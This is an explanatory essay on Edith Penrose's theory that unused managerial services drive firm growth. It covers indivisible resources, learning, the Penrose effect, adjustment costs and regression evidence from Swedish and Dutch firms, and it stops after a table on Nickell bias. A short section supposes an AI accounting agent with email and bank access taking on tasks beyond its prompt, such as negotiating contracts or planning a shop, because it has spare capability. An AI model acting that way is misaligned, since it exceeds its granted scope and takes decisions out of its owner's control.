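# Unused managerial resources as the engine of firm growth in Penrose's theory

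## What did Penrose mean by a firm, its resources and its growth?

Edith Penrose (1914–1996) was an American-born British economist. In her best-known book, *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she sought to explain how and why business firms grow. She looked for the main cause inside the firm, in resources it already has but does not fully use. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, reports a Google count of more than 46,000 citations of the book, the vast majority from management and strategy rather than economics.

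### How the book came about

Penrose grew up in California, where her father surveyed roads, and earned a degree in economics at Berkeley in 1936. She then did research for one of her teachers, the British economist Ernest Penrose, whom she later married. The work took her to the International Labour Office in Geneva and, during the war, to the staff of the American ambassador in London. In 1947 Ernest became a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and she enrolled there as a graduate student. Fritz Machlup, an Austrian émigré economist, supervised her doctoral thesis on the international patent system.

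Penrose began studying the growth of firms when Machlup and G. H. Evans, the head of the economics department, invited her to join a project funded by the Merrill Foundation. "I had no special interest in firms", she told an interviewer years later, but she had to earn some money and the topic seemed interesting. Pitelis (2009) reprints the passage in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm'*. Most of the project was empirical, and Penrose took on the theory. After nine months of reading and thinking, she decided that the theory of the firm she had learned as a student had no bearing on the problem. She spent some weeks of 1954 with the managers of the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals maker, published an outline of her argument in 1955, and was still working on the manuscript when she went to teach in Baghdad in 1957. From 1959 she taught in London. For most of her later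 career she wrote about oil companies and developing countries, and she seldom returned to her theory of firm growth.

### The question that price theory left open

The theory of the firm that Penrose learned as a student was part of the theory of prices. An economist who wants to explain the price of bread needs to know how bakeries respond when flour becomes more expensive or customers want more loaves. For that purpose, a bakery can be represented by just a curve showing the cost per loaf at each level of output. The cost falls at first, because the rent and the ovens serve more loaves, and in the textbook version it rises again once the business becomes hard to manage. The curve and the market price together determine the bakery's best output, which changes if either shifts. The theory leaves out how the bakery gets from the old size to the new one, who does the work and how long it takes.

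In a 1984 lecture, Penrose remarked that economists' firm "had no 'insides', so to speak" (quoted in Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*). Earlier economists had described it more fully. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist around 1900, compared firms to the trees of a forest, each with its own character and life cycle. *Edith T. Penrose* (Pattit, Pattit and Spender, 2024) describes how, in 1928, Arthur Pigou replaced Marshall's varied firms with an "equilibrium firm" that had no internal characteristics and was defined completely by market prices. Penrose probably met this version in her nine months of reading.

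A rival approach treated firms as organisms that are born, mature and decline. Penrose attacked it in a 1952 article. She argued that it left no room for human motives and decisions, even though everything known about growing firms suggested that a particular group of people was trying to do something.

Penrose was more tolerant of price theory. She wrote that it could cultivate its own garden so long as she could cultivate hers. This spared her a long quarrel, but the Oxford economist P. W. S. Andrews objected in his 1961 review of the book. He wrote that a theory of the growth of firms should surely contain generalisations about their economic environment, and that she had ruled those questions out at the start. Andrews had a point, because whether a bakery grows depends on its customers and competitors as well as its staff. A theory that starts inside the firm therefore has to account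 for outside influences too, and Penrose included them through what managers perceive.

### A firm is an organisation and a stock of resources

Penrose thought "firm" had no single correct meaning and that each analyst could define it to suit their question. For her own, she defined it as "an administrative organization and a collection of productive resources", which exists to produce and sell goods and services at a profit.

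The administrative organisation marks where the firm ends. Take a bakery with one shop, four bakers, an owner and an assistant manager. When the owner moves a baker from bread to pastry, she gives an instruction under a plan that the bakery itself has made. When she buys flour from a mill, she strikes a bargain with someone who is under no obligation to follow her plans. For Penrose the first is activity inside a firm and the second is activity in a market. (The bakery is a good deal smaller than the companies she had in mind. Langlois points out that she wrote in a period when large corporations under salaried managers dominated American business, and she confined her argument to incorporated industrial firms that operate for private profit, free of state regulation.)

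A resource is anything durable that the firm can use in production. The oven, the van, the recipes, the bakers and the two managers are all resources. Penrose counted staff as durable resources, even though the firm does not own them, because it suffers something very like a capital loss when people who know its work leave.

Much of the theory rests on the distinction between resources and the services they can yield. A productive service is a particular use to which a resource can be put, and one resource can yield many. The bakery's oven bakes bread from three until nine in the morning, but it could also bake pies in the afternoon, or bread for another shop. Penrose wrote that resources consist of "a bundle of potential services" (quoted in Managing Research Library's entry *resource*). As Mahoney (2009) puts it in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, strictly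 speaking, only the services go into production, not the resources themselves. A firm's unused services are those that its existing resources could yield but its present activities do not draw on, such as the baking the oven could do in the afternoon.

Penrose distinguished a resource from its services because the services depend on who uses the resource and what they know. Most economists of the time treated the two as the same thing, which did little harm in price theory. A firm buys resources for their known uses, but once they are in place, she wrote, "the range of services they are capable of yielding starts to change". A baker trained in pastry, for example, can use an oven in ways that other bakers cannot. The equipment people use also shapes the skills they develop. Two bakeries that buy identical ovens could therefore be good at quite different things five years later. Kor and Mahoney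 (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, take this to be her explanation of why firms in one industry differ in their opportunities and profits.

Services are harder to measure than resources. An observer can count a bakery's ovens but not the uses its staff might one day think of. Pattit and colleagues note that Penrose offered no measure of services and no testable formula linking resources to growth. The reasoning becomes circular if an observer infers from a firm's growth that it had valuable unused services, because no firm could then count as evidence against the theory. A fair test needs some sign of spare resources that the observer can record before the growth happens.

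Machlup worried while the book was still in draft that Penrose's concept of productive services was too broad. *Fritz Machlup's Methodology and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (Connell, 2007) quotes a letter of November 1955 in which he told her that the theory would make sense only if she confined productive services to those of managers, entrepreneurs and executives. He would rather the concept be too narrow than too wide. Penrose did not go that far, and in the published book machines and materials still yield services, though the services of managers matter most.

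### Two kinds of work at the top

Penrose divided managers' contributions into two kinds of service. Managerial services are the work of running present operations and carrying out new ideas, including plans for expansion, once the firm has adopted them. At the bakery this means drawing up the rota, ordering flour and checking the accounts; if the bakery opens a second shop, it also means fitting out the premises and training new staff. Entrepreneurial services are the work of noticing and proposing new things for the firm to do, and of deciding on plans for expansion. Penrose's list of these services, as Connell gives it, includes new products, new locations, major changes of technology, the recruitment of new managers, the raising of funds, basic changes in the firm's organisation, and plans for expansion, including the choice of method.

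Entrepreneurial and managerial services are kinds of work, and anyone can provide either, whatever their job title. An assistant manager who suggests selling to cafés provides an entrepreneurial service, and the owner who founded the business provides a managerial one each time she draws up the rota. Penrose described enterprise as a psychological disposition to take a chance in the hope of gain. She thought it had to come before calculation, because somebody must decide that it is worth looking for opportunities before the firm has any whose costs and returns it can work out.

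She calls the result the firm's productive opportunity, meaning the productive possibilities that its managers see and can take advantage of. Suppose a hospital near the bakery is about to change its bread supplier. The contract lies outside the bakery's productive opportunity if nobody at the bakery hears of it, if the owner does not want the risk, or if the bakery cannot bake that much bread by six in the morning.

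Demand and competition affect what a firm does through its managers' picture of them, which Penrose called an "image", a word she borrowed from the economist Kenneth Boulding. This is the nearest thing in the book to an answer to Andrews. Managers decide what the firm attempts based on what they expect, and the environment then confirms or refutes their judgement, for instance when the hospital sends the bread back. So two bakeries on the same street can face different opportunities. This makes prediction harder, because an outsider who knows about the hospital still doesn't know what the owner makes of it.

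### Why growth is a separate question from size

A firm's size is its state at one moment. Penrose saw growth as a process inside the firm, and Mahoney describes her as concerned with that process and "only incidentally" with size. She put growth first because she did not believe that firms have a best size.

The usual argument for a best size was that large firms become too hard to manage, so their costs must eventually rise. In Connell's account, Penrose replied that this holds if knowledge does not change, because the managers' services then stay the same while the firm gets bigger. An owner can inspect every tray each morning in two shops but not in ten. Firms that grow, however, usually change how they manage themselves. They appoint shop managers and divide up the work of the head office, and some of the skill this takes develops only with experience of the particular organisation.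 If firms can keep adapting in this way, the argument does not establish a size at which costs must rise, though there may still be a limit to how fast firms can adapt.

Penrose distinguished economies of size from economies of growth. Economies of size are savings that come from being large, such as the lower price a chain of twenty bakeries pays for flour. Economies of growth are advantages that a particular firm has in expanding in a particular direction because of the services it already has. A bakery with an oven free in the afternoon and a baker who knows pastry can start selling pies at a lower cost than a newcomer who must buy an oven and find a baker, even if the bakery has only one shop. Once the pie business is running, it may be no more efficient as part of the bakery than it would be on its own, so an economy of growth can justify expansion without giving the larger firm any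 lasting benefit.

In 1984, Penrose recalled having asked whether something in the nature of any firm necessarily limited its rate of growth. In a later foreword to the book, the question also covered what promotes growth. Her answer was that firms expand because they always have resources whose services their current work does not use up, above all their managers' time and knowledge. She also held that the managers who already have experience in the firm limit how fast it can expand.

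In a sentence that Kor and Mahoney quote, Penrose limits this to "the enterprising firm", for which unused services are "a challenge to innovate, an incentive to expand, and a source of competitive advantage". She had little to say about firms that are much like other firms and never grow. Her main subject was organic growth, in which a firm hires and invests for itself. She covered acquisitive growth, in which it buys other firms, in a separate chapter.

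### A similar question about AI

Penrose wrote about people working in organisations. Her claim is now also interesting because some computer systems can do far more than their current task requires. Would such a system take on more activity because it had spare capability, even if nobody had given it growth as a goal?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce code. A prompt is the text, including any instructions, that a person or another program gives the model. A tool is software, such as a web search or a payment system, that the model can operate by writing a command. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to act, reading the results and choosing its next step. It often has a memory that lasts from one task to another.

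Suppose the bakery's owner gives an AI agent the job of keeping the accounts, and it finishes a week's entries in four minutes. The owner's prompt covers only the accounts, but the agent has access to the bakery's email and bank account, and could probably negotiate with the flour mill or plan a second shop. An assistant manager with that much spare time might well start on the flour contract, and Penrose's theory gives reasons to expect this. Whether any of those reasons apply to the agent depends on how much of the theory rests on what managers want.

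## Why do firms always have unused managerial services, and how do these push them to expand?

Penrose thought that even a careful owner could not hire and buy only what the firm needs, so some managerial time would go unused. She wrote that the internal inducements to expand come largely from a pool of unused services, resources and special knowledge that "will always be found within any firm" (quoted in Pitelis, 2007, *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*). She had three reasons for saying "always": resources come in indivisible units, firms can use them in more specialised ways as output rises, and ordinary work keeps producing new knowledge.

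### Resources come in lumps

A bakery can buy flour by the kilo, but it has to buy a whole oven and usually has to hire an experienced manager full-time, even if it needs only part of what each can do. Economists had long known that this leads to waste. The English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that a factory has higher costs unless its number of workers is a multiple of the number that the best division of its work requires. Penrose took the idea from Babbage and from two later economists, Austin Robinson and P. Sargant Florence. In her 1955 article, quoted in Pitelis (2009), she wrote that to use all its resources fully, a firm must produce at least the least common multiple of the outputs that the smallest available unit of each resource can yield.

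Suppose the bakery has grown into a small factory that sells bread by the crate. One oven bakes 300 crates a day, one packing line handles 400, and one manager can oversee 500. If customers want 600 crates a day, the bakery needs two of each. The ovens run at full capacity, but the packing lines could handle 800 crates and the managers could oversee 1,000, so the lines are 25% idle and the managers 40%.

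The owner might try to put the idle capacity to work by selling more bread:

| Crates a day | Ovens | Packing lines | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 (none idle) | 2 (25% idle) | 2 (40% idle) |
| 1,000 | 4 (17% idle) | 3 (17% idle) | 2 (none idle) |
| 1,200 | 4 (none idle) | 3 (none idle) | 3 (20% idle) |
| 6,000 | 20 (none idle) | 15 (none idle) | 12 (none idle) |
| 6,300 | 21 (none idle) | 16 (2% idle) | 13 (3% idle) |

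At 1,000 crates both managers are busy, but the bakery has had to buy ovens and a packing line that it doesn't fully use. At 1,200 the equipment is fully used, but a third manager has time to spare. The bakery would have to reach 6,000 crates, ten times its starting output, before nothing was idle, because that is the smallest number divisible by 300, 400 and 500. One more order would leave something idle again.

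If lumpy resources were the only source of unused services, the inducement to expand would fade as firms grew. At any output, the bakery has less than one oven, one packing line and one manager to spare, which is a lot for a firm with two managers but very little for a firm with thirteen. A firm that happened to reach 6,000 crates would have no internal reason to go further. An owner could also shrink the surplus by renting out the packing line in the afternoons. Nair, Trendowski and Judge (2008), in their review of Penrose's book, *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm, by Edith T. Penrose*, explain excess resources by lumpiness alone, which leaves out the parts of her argument that could keep a large firm growing.

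### Larger firms use resources in more specialised ways

The table includes only idle capacity, but a manager who is busy all day can still have unused services, because she can do many things besides the job she was hired for. Penrose wrote in 1955 that most of these other services will remain unused.

One of the bakery's managers, say, is very good at negotiating with supermarkets. At 600 crates a day, the bakery needs only half a day of negotiating each week, so she spends the rest of her time on rotas and invoices, which her colleague could do equally well. Penrose argued that a firm tries above all to make full use of the most valuable specialised services of its resources. The bakery would have to sell far more bread for this manager to negotiate full-time.

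If the firm does grow that much, somebody else must take over the rotas, and that person is another indivisible resource. If the negotiator can handle the sale of 7,000 crates a day, the smallest output at which nothing is idle rises from 6,000 crates a day to 42,000, the lowest common multiple of 6,000 and 7,000. Penrose saw this process as self-reinforcing, writing that "specialization leads to higher common multiples, higher common multiples to greater specialization".

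A growing firm takes on new kinds of specialists and machines, each with some idle capacity, so the total surplus can rise with the firm's size. This partly fixes the weakness in the argument from indivisible resources. How far the surplus rises depends on how many new kinds of resource the firm acquires, and a chain opening its hundredth identical shop acquires hardly any.

### Ordinary work creates new services

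Even a firm that reached the right multiple would not stay there, because, in Penrose's words, "new productive services are continually being created" as it operates. Connell describes production in Penrose's theory as yielding both goods and knowledge about how to make them.

The knowledge managers gain on the job adds to unused services by saving them time and by letting them do work they couldn't do before. After a year, the assistant manager draws up the rota in two hours instead of five, which frees three hours a week at no extra cost to the firm. She has also learned which cafés pay their bills on time, so she can judge whether a delivery round to cafés would be worth running. She couldn't have judged this a year earlier, even with more time.

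Penrose distinguished experience from knowledge that people can pass on. Experience changes the person who has it and "can never be transmitted" (quoted by Kor and Mahoney). The bakery can write down a recipe, which a rival can copy, but not the assistant manager's sense of when a supermarket buyer is bluffing.

Of the three sources, new knowledge matters most for the claim that the surplus never disappears. With only indivisible resources and specialisation, a firm would be using everything at some output, however large. If staff keep learning, that output keeps moving. New knowledge is also the hardest source to observe. An accountant can work out from the order book that a packing line is 25% idle, but no record shows that the assistant manager could now run a delivery round.

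### Why managers are the central case

Machlup wanted to confine the theory to the services of managers and entrepreneurs. Penrose didn't agree, but her argument is strongest for managers because of the work that expansion requires of them. If the bakery starts making pies, the oven is occupied for as long as the bakery sells them, but the managers who plan the pies are heavily occupied only at the beginning, when they have to choose the range, find suppliers, hire a pastry cook and deal with the first complaints. Once the pie business becomes routine, running it takes far less of their time.

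At 600 crates a day, the bakery's two managers have 32 spare hours a week between them, 40% of their combined 80. Suppose launching the pies takes all 32 hours each week for six months, and supervising them afterwards takes 16. The other 16 hours are then free again. Penrose wrote that the managerial services absorbed in planning "will be gradually released and become available for further planning". In his summary of the book, Mahoney attributes this release to learning, since the managers need less time once they know how to do the work.

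They also finish the project able to do more than when they started. Penrose argued in 1955 that the services a firm's managers can provide tend to increase between making a plan and completing it, because experience brings new and specialised abilities as well as a general improvement in skill. The bakery's managers have now launched a product, which neither had done before, and the next launch should take them less time.

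This explains how managers can be both a firm's scarcest resource and an underused one. They are scarce during an expansion because only people inside the firm have experience of it, and this limits how fast the firm can grow. They have time to spare once the expansion has settled down, because a firm with enough managers to carry out its plans will tend to have more than it needs to run the expanded business.

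Managers also affect how much the firm gets out of its other resources. An oven that is empty in the afternoon, for example, stays empty until somebody thinks of a use for it. Freeing managers' time can therefore bring other idle resources into use, whereas an idle oven doesn't free any of a manager's time.

### What an idle manager costs

Unused services give a firm a reason to expand because it has already paid for them. Suppose the bakery's two managers cost £125 a day each, or £250 together. Since 40% of their time is idle, the bakery pays £100 a day for time it doesn't use.

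The bakery's owner is considering selling pies, which at first would take up all of the idle managerial time. Ingredients, the pastry cook's wages and other expenses would come to £60 a day. A newcomer selling the same pies would also have to pay £100 a day for management, so the pies would have to earn £160 a day to cover their costs. The bakery already pays for its management, so its pies need to earn only £60. If the pies would bring in £110 a day, selling them would be worthwhile for the bakery but not for the newcomer. Pitelis (2007) describes such unused services as available at a marginal cost of almost nothing, meaning that using them adds almost nothing to the firm's costs.

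The same reasoning applies to selling more bread. The managers' £250 comes to about 42p a crate at 600 crates a day and 25p at 1,000. Lazonick (2020), in *Is the Most Unproductive Firm the Foundation of the Most Efficient Economy?*, puts this at the centre of his theory of innovative firms, which builds on Penrose. In his theory, a firm takes on a high fixed cost, much of it for its employees' learning, and then sells enough to bring the cost per unit down. Those sales are uncertain. If the bakery cannot sell the extra 400 crates, it still spends 42p a crate on managers and must also pay for the new ovens.

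"Almost nothing" is also often too low a figure, because it assumes that the managers' time has no other use. Penrose set a stricter standard in a passage that Kor and Mahoney quote, writing that a new activity succeeds only if it proves "a better use of resources of the firm than any alternative use". If the managers could save £40 a day by spending the same hours on reducing waste, the pies would have to earn £100 to be worth making. If the saving were £100, the pies would have to earn £160, and the bakery would have no advantage over the newcomer.

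This matters particularly for unused services that specialisation reveals. The manager who is good at negotiating is already busy, so when she spends an extra hour with supermarkets, somebody else has to cover an hour of her work on the rotas. Her unused ability is valuable but, unlike an idle afternoon, it isn't free to use. Even an idle afternoon is free only while the owner intends to keep both managers on the payroll.

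Richard Cyert and James March gave spare resources a more passive role in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They used the word slack for resources beyond those an organisation needs to keep going, and suggested that slack provides money for innovations that managers would refuse to fund in harder times. Pitelis argues that Penrose went further, because in her theory the low cost of using spare resources gives managers a reason to look for new activities. He also notes that groups within a firm may want to spend slack on other things, such as comforts for themselves. The £100 saving therefore makes the pies attractive to someone looking for profit, but the firm may still choose not to bake them.

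Managers may not notice the saving. Chen, Doyle and Fanning (2012), in *Penrose's "unused services"*, argue that managers tend to overlook their firms' unused services. They borrow two ideas from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu: the arrangement of a firm's existing resources and the propensity to grow that this arrangement creates. In their view, this propensity has an effect only when the management team recognises what its resources could do. At the bakery, the managers' 32 spare hours a week are probably scattered through long conversations, unhurried paperwork and early departures rather than grouped into four empty days, so the owner may well believe that both managers are fully occupied.

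### Why idle services also set the direction of growth

The £100 saving applies to pies because the bakery's managers know about ovens, food hygiene and grocers. It wouldn't apply to shoes, because the managers would need months to learn the trade, and a newcomer who already understood shoes could do the same managing in a fraction of the time. An unused service saves money only in activities that it suits, so a firm's spare services make some kinds of expansion much more profitable than others. Penrose called them "a selective force in determining the direction of expansion". Mahoney points out in his summary that if resources were completely unspecialised, a firm could in principle produce anything, and its idle services would not affect the direction of its expansion.

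Unused services also influence what managers look for. An owner whose oven is free every afternoon has a reason to read about pastry and to notice when a pie shop closes. In Penrose's view, spare resources shape a firm's search for knowledge in this way, and managers then use that knowledge to find further uses for the resources.

Langlois gives the example of the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals maker that Penrose had studied. During the Second World War, the firm developed a new cellulose gum to replace a lubricant that had become unavailable. Its managers were sure that the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were. They advertised in the trade press, challenging potential customers to think of some, and companies in a wide range of apparently unrelated businesses were soon buying it. Hercules expanded by building on a resource it already had, but the resource alone didn't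 determine which markets it entered, because customers worked out the uses.

In her summary of the Hercules case, quoted in Pitelis (2009), Penrose wrote that unused resources "largely determine" the direction of expansion, but she allowed that demand for particular products may be the main influence in the short term. If every café in town suddenly wants sourdough, for example, the bakery will make it regardless of what its managers have time for.

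Lazonick describes a similar pattern over a longer period, in which a firm builds up capabilities in one line of business and, as that line matures, moves those it no longer needs there into a related one. He contrasts this with the American conglomerates of the 1960s, which bought companies in unrelated industries on the theory that a good manager could manage anything. They collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s because, in his account, they had become unmanageable. The contrast suggests that managers' spare time is worth much less outside the business they know. This evidence is indirect because the conglomerates grew by buying other firms, whereas Penrose was mainly concerned with growth from within.

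### Does the surplus ever run out?

The first two expansions in the table each used up one kind of idle capacity and created another. When the bakery grew to 1,000 crates to occupy its managers, it ended up with idle ovens. When it filled the ovens, it had to hire a manager it didn't fully need. Penrose compared the problem to a jigsaw puzzle in which some awkward corners always stick out. She concluded that a firm is unlikely to reach a point where it has no internal incentive to expand further.

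The business historian Alfred Chandler reached a similar view by studying large American companies. In a passage that Langlois quotes, he wrote that the units of such a company rarely all operated at the same speed and capacity, and that this imbalance put constant pressure on the company to grow. Chandler was writing about firms that had already become large, so his history offers little evidence of how many others had the same imbalance but did not grow.

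Penrose's conclusion requires more than some surplus after each round of expansion, because the surplus could shrink every time. The bakery's managers began with 32 spare hours a week. They used all of them to launch the pies, and half came free afterwards. If they have learned nothing, they have 16 hours for the next project. If half the hours they use continue to come free after each project, they will then have eight, then four, then two. After five rounds, they will have one spare hour a week, and supervising the new activities will take up the other 31.

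Learning changes the result. Let *S* be the spare hours at the start of a round, *a* the share of them that the new activity goes on needing once it is routine, and *L* the hours that experience saves on all the managers' other work during the round. The spare hours at the start of the next round are then:

*S*(next) = (1 − *a*) × *S* + *L*

In the bakery's case, *S* is 32 and *a* is one half. If learning saves 16 hours in each round, the managers have 32 spare hours every time and the process can go on indefinitely. If it saves six, their spare time falls from round to round and settles at 12 hours, which is *L* divided by *a*. The surplus shrinks whenever learning saves fewer hours than the new activity permanently takes up. Even a constant surplus becomes a smaller proportion of the firm as it grows, so the hours saved would have to increase for the bakery to keep growing at the same percentage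 rate.

Hiring can also add unused services. A new manager brings a full week of hours even if the bakery needs only a day of them, although at first he takes up the time of the people who train him. Hiring therefore keeps the surplus from vanishing altogether. But this surplus exists because managers have to be hired whole, so it is always less than one manager and matters less as the firm grows. In a large firm, unused services remain a strong inducement to expand only if its people keep learning or it keeps adding new kinds of resource.

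Penrose accepted most of this, since her argument that firms have no best size also depended on knowledge continuing to grow. That assumption seems safe for a firm that is trying new things but is less safe for one that repeats itself, because managers learn less from their tenth pie shop than from their first.

Competition can also stop managers' time from being freed. The example assumed that the pies, once established, would need only half the attention they took to launch. If a rival instead brings out a better pie every few months, the managers must keep changing recipes, prices and suppliers, and few of the 32 hours come free. Penrose warned that a firm entering a new field must consider whether its resources will be enough to keep up with competitors' innovations, both there and in the fields it already occupies. In the calculation, strong competition pushes *a* towards one, and the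 bakery then has spare hours for another project only if its managers are still getting faster at everything else.

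## What limits the pace of growth, and do firms slow down as predicted?

Spare managerial time gives a firm a reason to expand, but Penrose argued that the supply of experienced managers also limits how fast it can grow, even when it has plenty of customers and money. As a result, a firm that grows fast in one period tends to grow more slowly in the next, a pattern economists call the Penrose effect.

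### Why a firm can't simply hire more managers

The bakery could hire a manager from a rival, and within a day he would understand its ovens and prices. But he wouldn't know which baker can be trusted with a new recipe, or that the owner means no when saying "let's think about it." Penrose thought that a firm's people are useful to it partly because they have worked together, and a firm can't get that experience by hiring from outside.

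Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain Penrose's reasoning. Experienced managers must at least know and approve a firm's plans, even if they don't control every detail. New managers cannot learn this role from a manual, because the way a firm reaches decisions is too complicated to write down. They have to learn it by working alongside experienced managers, which takes up those managers' time too. In the short run, then, the firm has a nearly fixed supply of the managers it needs, whatever salary it offers.

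A firm can, for a while, open shops faster than its managers can supervise them and put recruits in charge of other recruits. Penrose expected the quality of the firm's work to suffer, and wrote that "a period of 'stagnation' may follow" while the organisation catches up.

### A model of managers' time

In a passage quoted by Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm’s expansion process*, Penrose wrote that a firm's maximum rate of growth depends on how much managerial service is available and how much of it expansion requires. A simple model puts numbers on this. Managers divide their time between running what the firm already does and adding to it:

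managers = (running cost × output) + (expansion cost × added output)

Running existing shops and opening new ones both take managers' time. Suppose the bakery has become a chain of 1,000 shops with 100 managers. Running the shops takes 80 of them, or 0.08 of a manager per shop. Opening a new shop takes 0.2 manager-years, or about ten weeks of one manager's time. The 20 managers left over can open 100 shops in the first year, so the chain grows by 10%. In the second year, running 1,100 shops takes 88 managers. The other 12 can open only 60 shops, and growth drops to about 5.5%.

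| Year | Shops at start | Managers running them | Managers left to expand | Shops added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 88 | 12 | 60 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1,160 | 92.8 | 7.2 | 36 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1,196 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 22 | 1.8% |

If nothing else changes, the chain creeps towards 1,250 shops, at which point running them occupies all 100 managers.

Learning can prevent the slowdown. To grow by 10% again in the second year, the chain must open 110 shops, which takes 22 managers and leaves 78 to run the existing 1,100. Those 78 are enough if each shop needs about 11% less of their time than before, perhaps because ordering and staffing have become routine. Otherwise the chain needs 110 managers, 10% more than it had. In general, a firm can keep growing at a constant rate only if its number of managers grows as fast as its output, or if running the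 firm keeps taking less of their time.

Hiring also takes up managers' time, which the equation so far leaves out. Suppose each recruit takes half a year of an experienced manager's time to train and becomes useful only in the following year. A chain that uses all 20 of its spare managers to open shops has nobody left to train recruits, so it starts the second year with the same 100 managers. Another chain could use 16 of them to open 80 shops and the other four to train eight recruits. It would then have 1,080 shops and 108 managers, in the same proportion as before, and could keep growing by 8% a year. By the end of the second year it would have 1,166 shops, slightly more than the 1,160 of the first chain, which began by growing 10%.

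Both chains face the same limit, but only the impatient one slows down. This slowdown, the Penrose effect, appears only when firms grow faster than they can train managers, either because they plan badly or because an opportunity is short-lived. If most firms were as patient as the second chain, a test using growth figures would find no Penrose effect even though the limit exists.

### From managers' time to adjustment costs

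To fit Penrose's limit into the rest of their theory, economists had to express it in money. The British economist Robin Marris did this in the early 1960s, and the name "Penrose effect" goes back to him. In his model, a firm grows by launching new products, and the faster it launches them, the less attention its managers can give to each. More launches then fail, so beyond some point, managers who choose faster growth earn the firm a lower return on its capital.

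In the late 1960s the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa turned the idea into a cost curve. He assumed that a firm must spend more than £1 to increase its productive capital by £1, and that the extra rises with the speed of growth. For example, a firm might spend 5.5% of the value of its capital to grow by 5%, 12% to grow by 10%, and 28% to grow by 20%. The amounts above 5%, 10% and 20% are adjustment costs, which come from growing quickly rather than from the price of the new resources. Robert Lucas and Arthur Treadway built similar costs into the general theory of investment at about the same time. In that theory adjustment costs can have many causes, such as the disruption of installing machines, so evidence of them doesn't necessarily show that managers are the cause.

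Uzawa's curve is easier to use than a count of managers, but it leaves out the strain of recent growth, which Penrose cared about. The cost of growing this year depends only on this year's growth, so a firm that has just expanded is no more stretched than one that hasn't. The curve even suggests the opposite of the Penrose effect. With the figures above, growing by 20% in a single year costs 28% of the firm's capital, while growing by 10% in each of two years costs about 25%. A firm with a large new order would therefore spread its expansion out, so growth in one year would tend to be followed by growth in the next.

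Penrose's theory can therefore predict either steadier growth or growth that stops and starts, depending on whether the strain on managers carries over from one year to the next. The economist Paul Geroski argued in 2005 that adjustment costs are probably not very high, because they have so little visible effect on firms' growth rates.

### Swedish and Dutch firms

The most direct test is to follow many firms for several years and see whether fast growth in one year predicts slower growth in the next. In *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (2011), Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues did this for 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. They measured size by number of employees and separated organic growth from growth through acquisitions.

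The coefficient of the previous year's organic growth on the current year's was −0.096, so a firm that grew ten percentage points faster than it otherwise would have in one year grew about one point slower in the next. Penrose predicted a slowdown, but this one is far milder than the drop from 10% to 5.5% in the model. Acquisitions were followed by faster organic growth, with a coefficient of +0.092. The team's explanation was that an acquired firm brings new knowledge and new combinations of resources, and that these opportunities outweigh the work of absorbing it.

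Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose’s Theory*, repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. The slowdown after organic growth was much larger, with a coefficient of −0.440. When they added growth from earlier years, the effect was strongest for the previous year (−0.466) and faded to −0.130, −0.092 and −0.051 for growth two, three and four years back. One would expect the effect to fade if recruits take a year or two to become useful.

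The result for acquisitions changed sign. The coefficient for the previous year was −0.013, but acquisitions made two, three and four years earlier were associated with faster organic growth (+0.018, +0.011 and +0.008). In Penrose's terms, the buyer's managers must first combine the two firms' payrolls, accounts and staff, and only later have time to use what they have bought. The effects are small. By the replication's calculations, acquiring 10% more employees lowered organic growth by 0.09 percentage points the next year and raised it by 0.21 points in total over four years.

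Differences between the firms may explain part of the disagreement. A typical firm had about 13 employees in the Dutch sample and 42 in the Swedish one. The first-year harm from acquisitions was concentrated in small firms, where the coefficient was −0.114, compared with −0.010 in larger firms. A firm with 13 employees may have only one or two managers to handle an acquisition. The Dutch acquirers usually also hired workers directly in the same year, which would have stretched their managers further.

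Acquisitions of moderately related businesses had the most lasting benefit in the Dutch data. This finding is less secure than the others. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study that used data up to 2016, reported that acquisitions did less harm the less related they were.

### How much of the slowdown comes from the method?

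Comparing firms with one another can hide a slowdown, because some firms are better than others and grow faster year after year. The replication therefore uses fixed effects, comparing each firm's growth in a given year with that firm's own average, which removes permanent differences between firms.

When researchers have only a few years of data for each firm, however, comparing growth with the firm's own average creates a false slowdown. Suppose a firm's growth over three years is 12%, 0% and 0%, purely by luck. Its average is 4%, so the first year counts as eight points above average and the second as four points below. The second year looks like a setback only because the first raised the average. The British economist Stephen Nickell calculated the size of this distortion in 1981. If growth is random from year to year, the regression gives a coefficient of about −1/*T*, where *T* is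 the number of observations per firm.

The Swedish panel has about nine observations per firm, and the Dutch one has 4.2. The Dutch team says it used the same model as the Swedish study. If both teams used fixed effects, then by Nickell's formula random growth would produce coefficients of about −0.11 in the Swedish panel and −0.24 in the Dutch one. That would account for the whole of the Swedish coefficient and a little over half of the Dutch one.

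It isn't safe just to subtract these figures, though, because both regressions also control for the firm's size in the previous year. Size suffers from a similar distortion. A firm that is below its own average size must be above it in some other year, so small firms seem destined to grow. The two distortions interact, and the outcome depends on when the researchers count the staff. Extending Nickell's algebra to a regression with both past growth and past size gives the following coefficients for firms whose growth is entirely random:

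| | Sweden | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per firm | 9 | 4.2 |
| Reported coefficient | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Random growth, no control for size | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Random growth, size at end of previous year | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Random growth, size at start of previous year | −0.27 | −0.55 |

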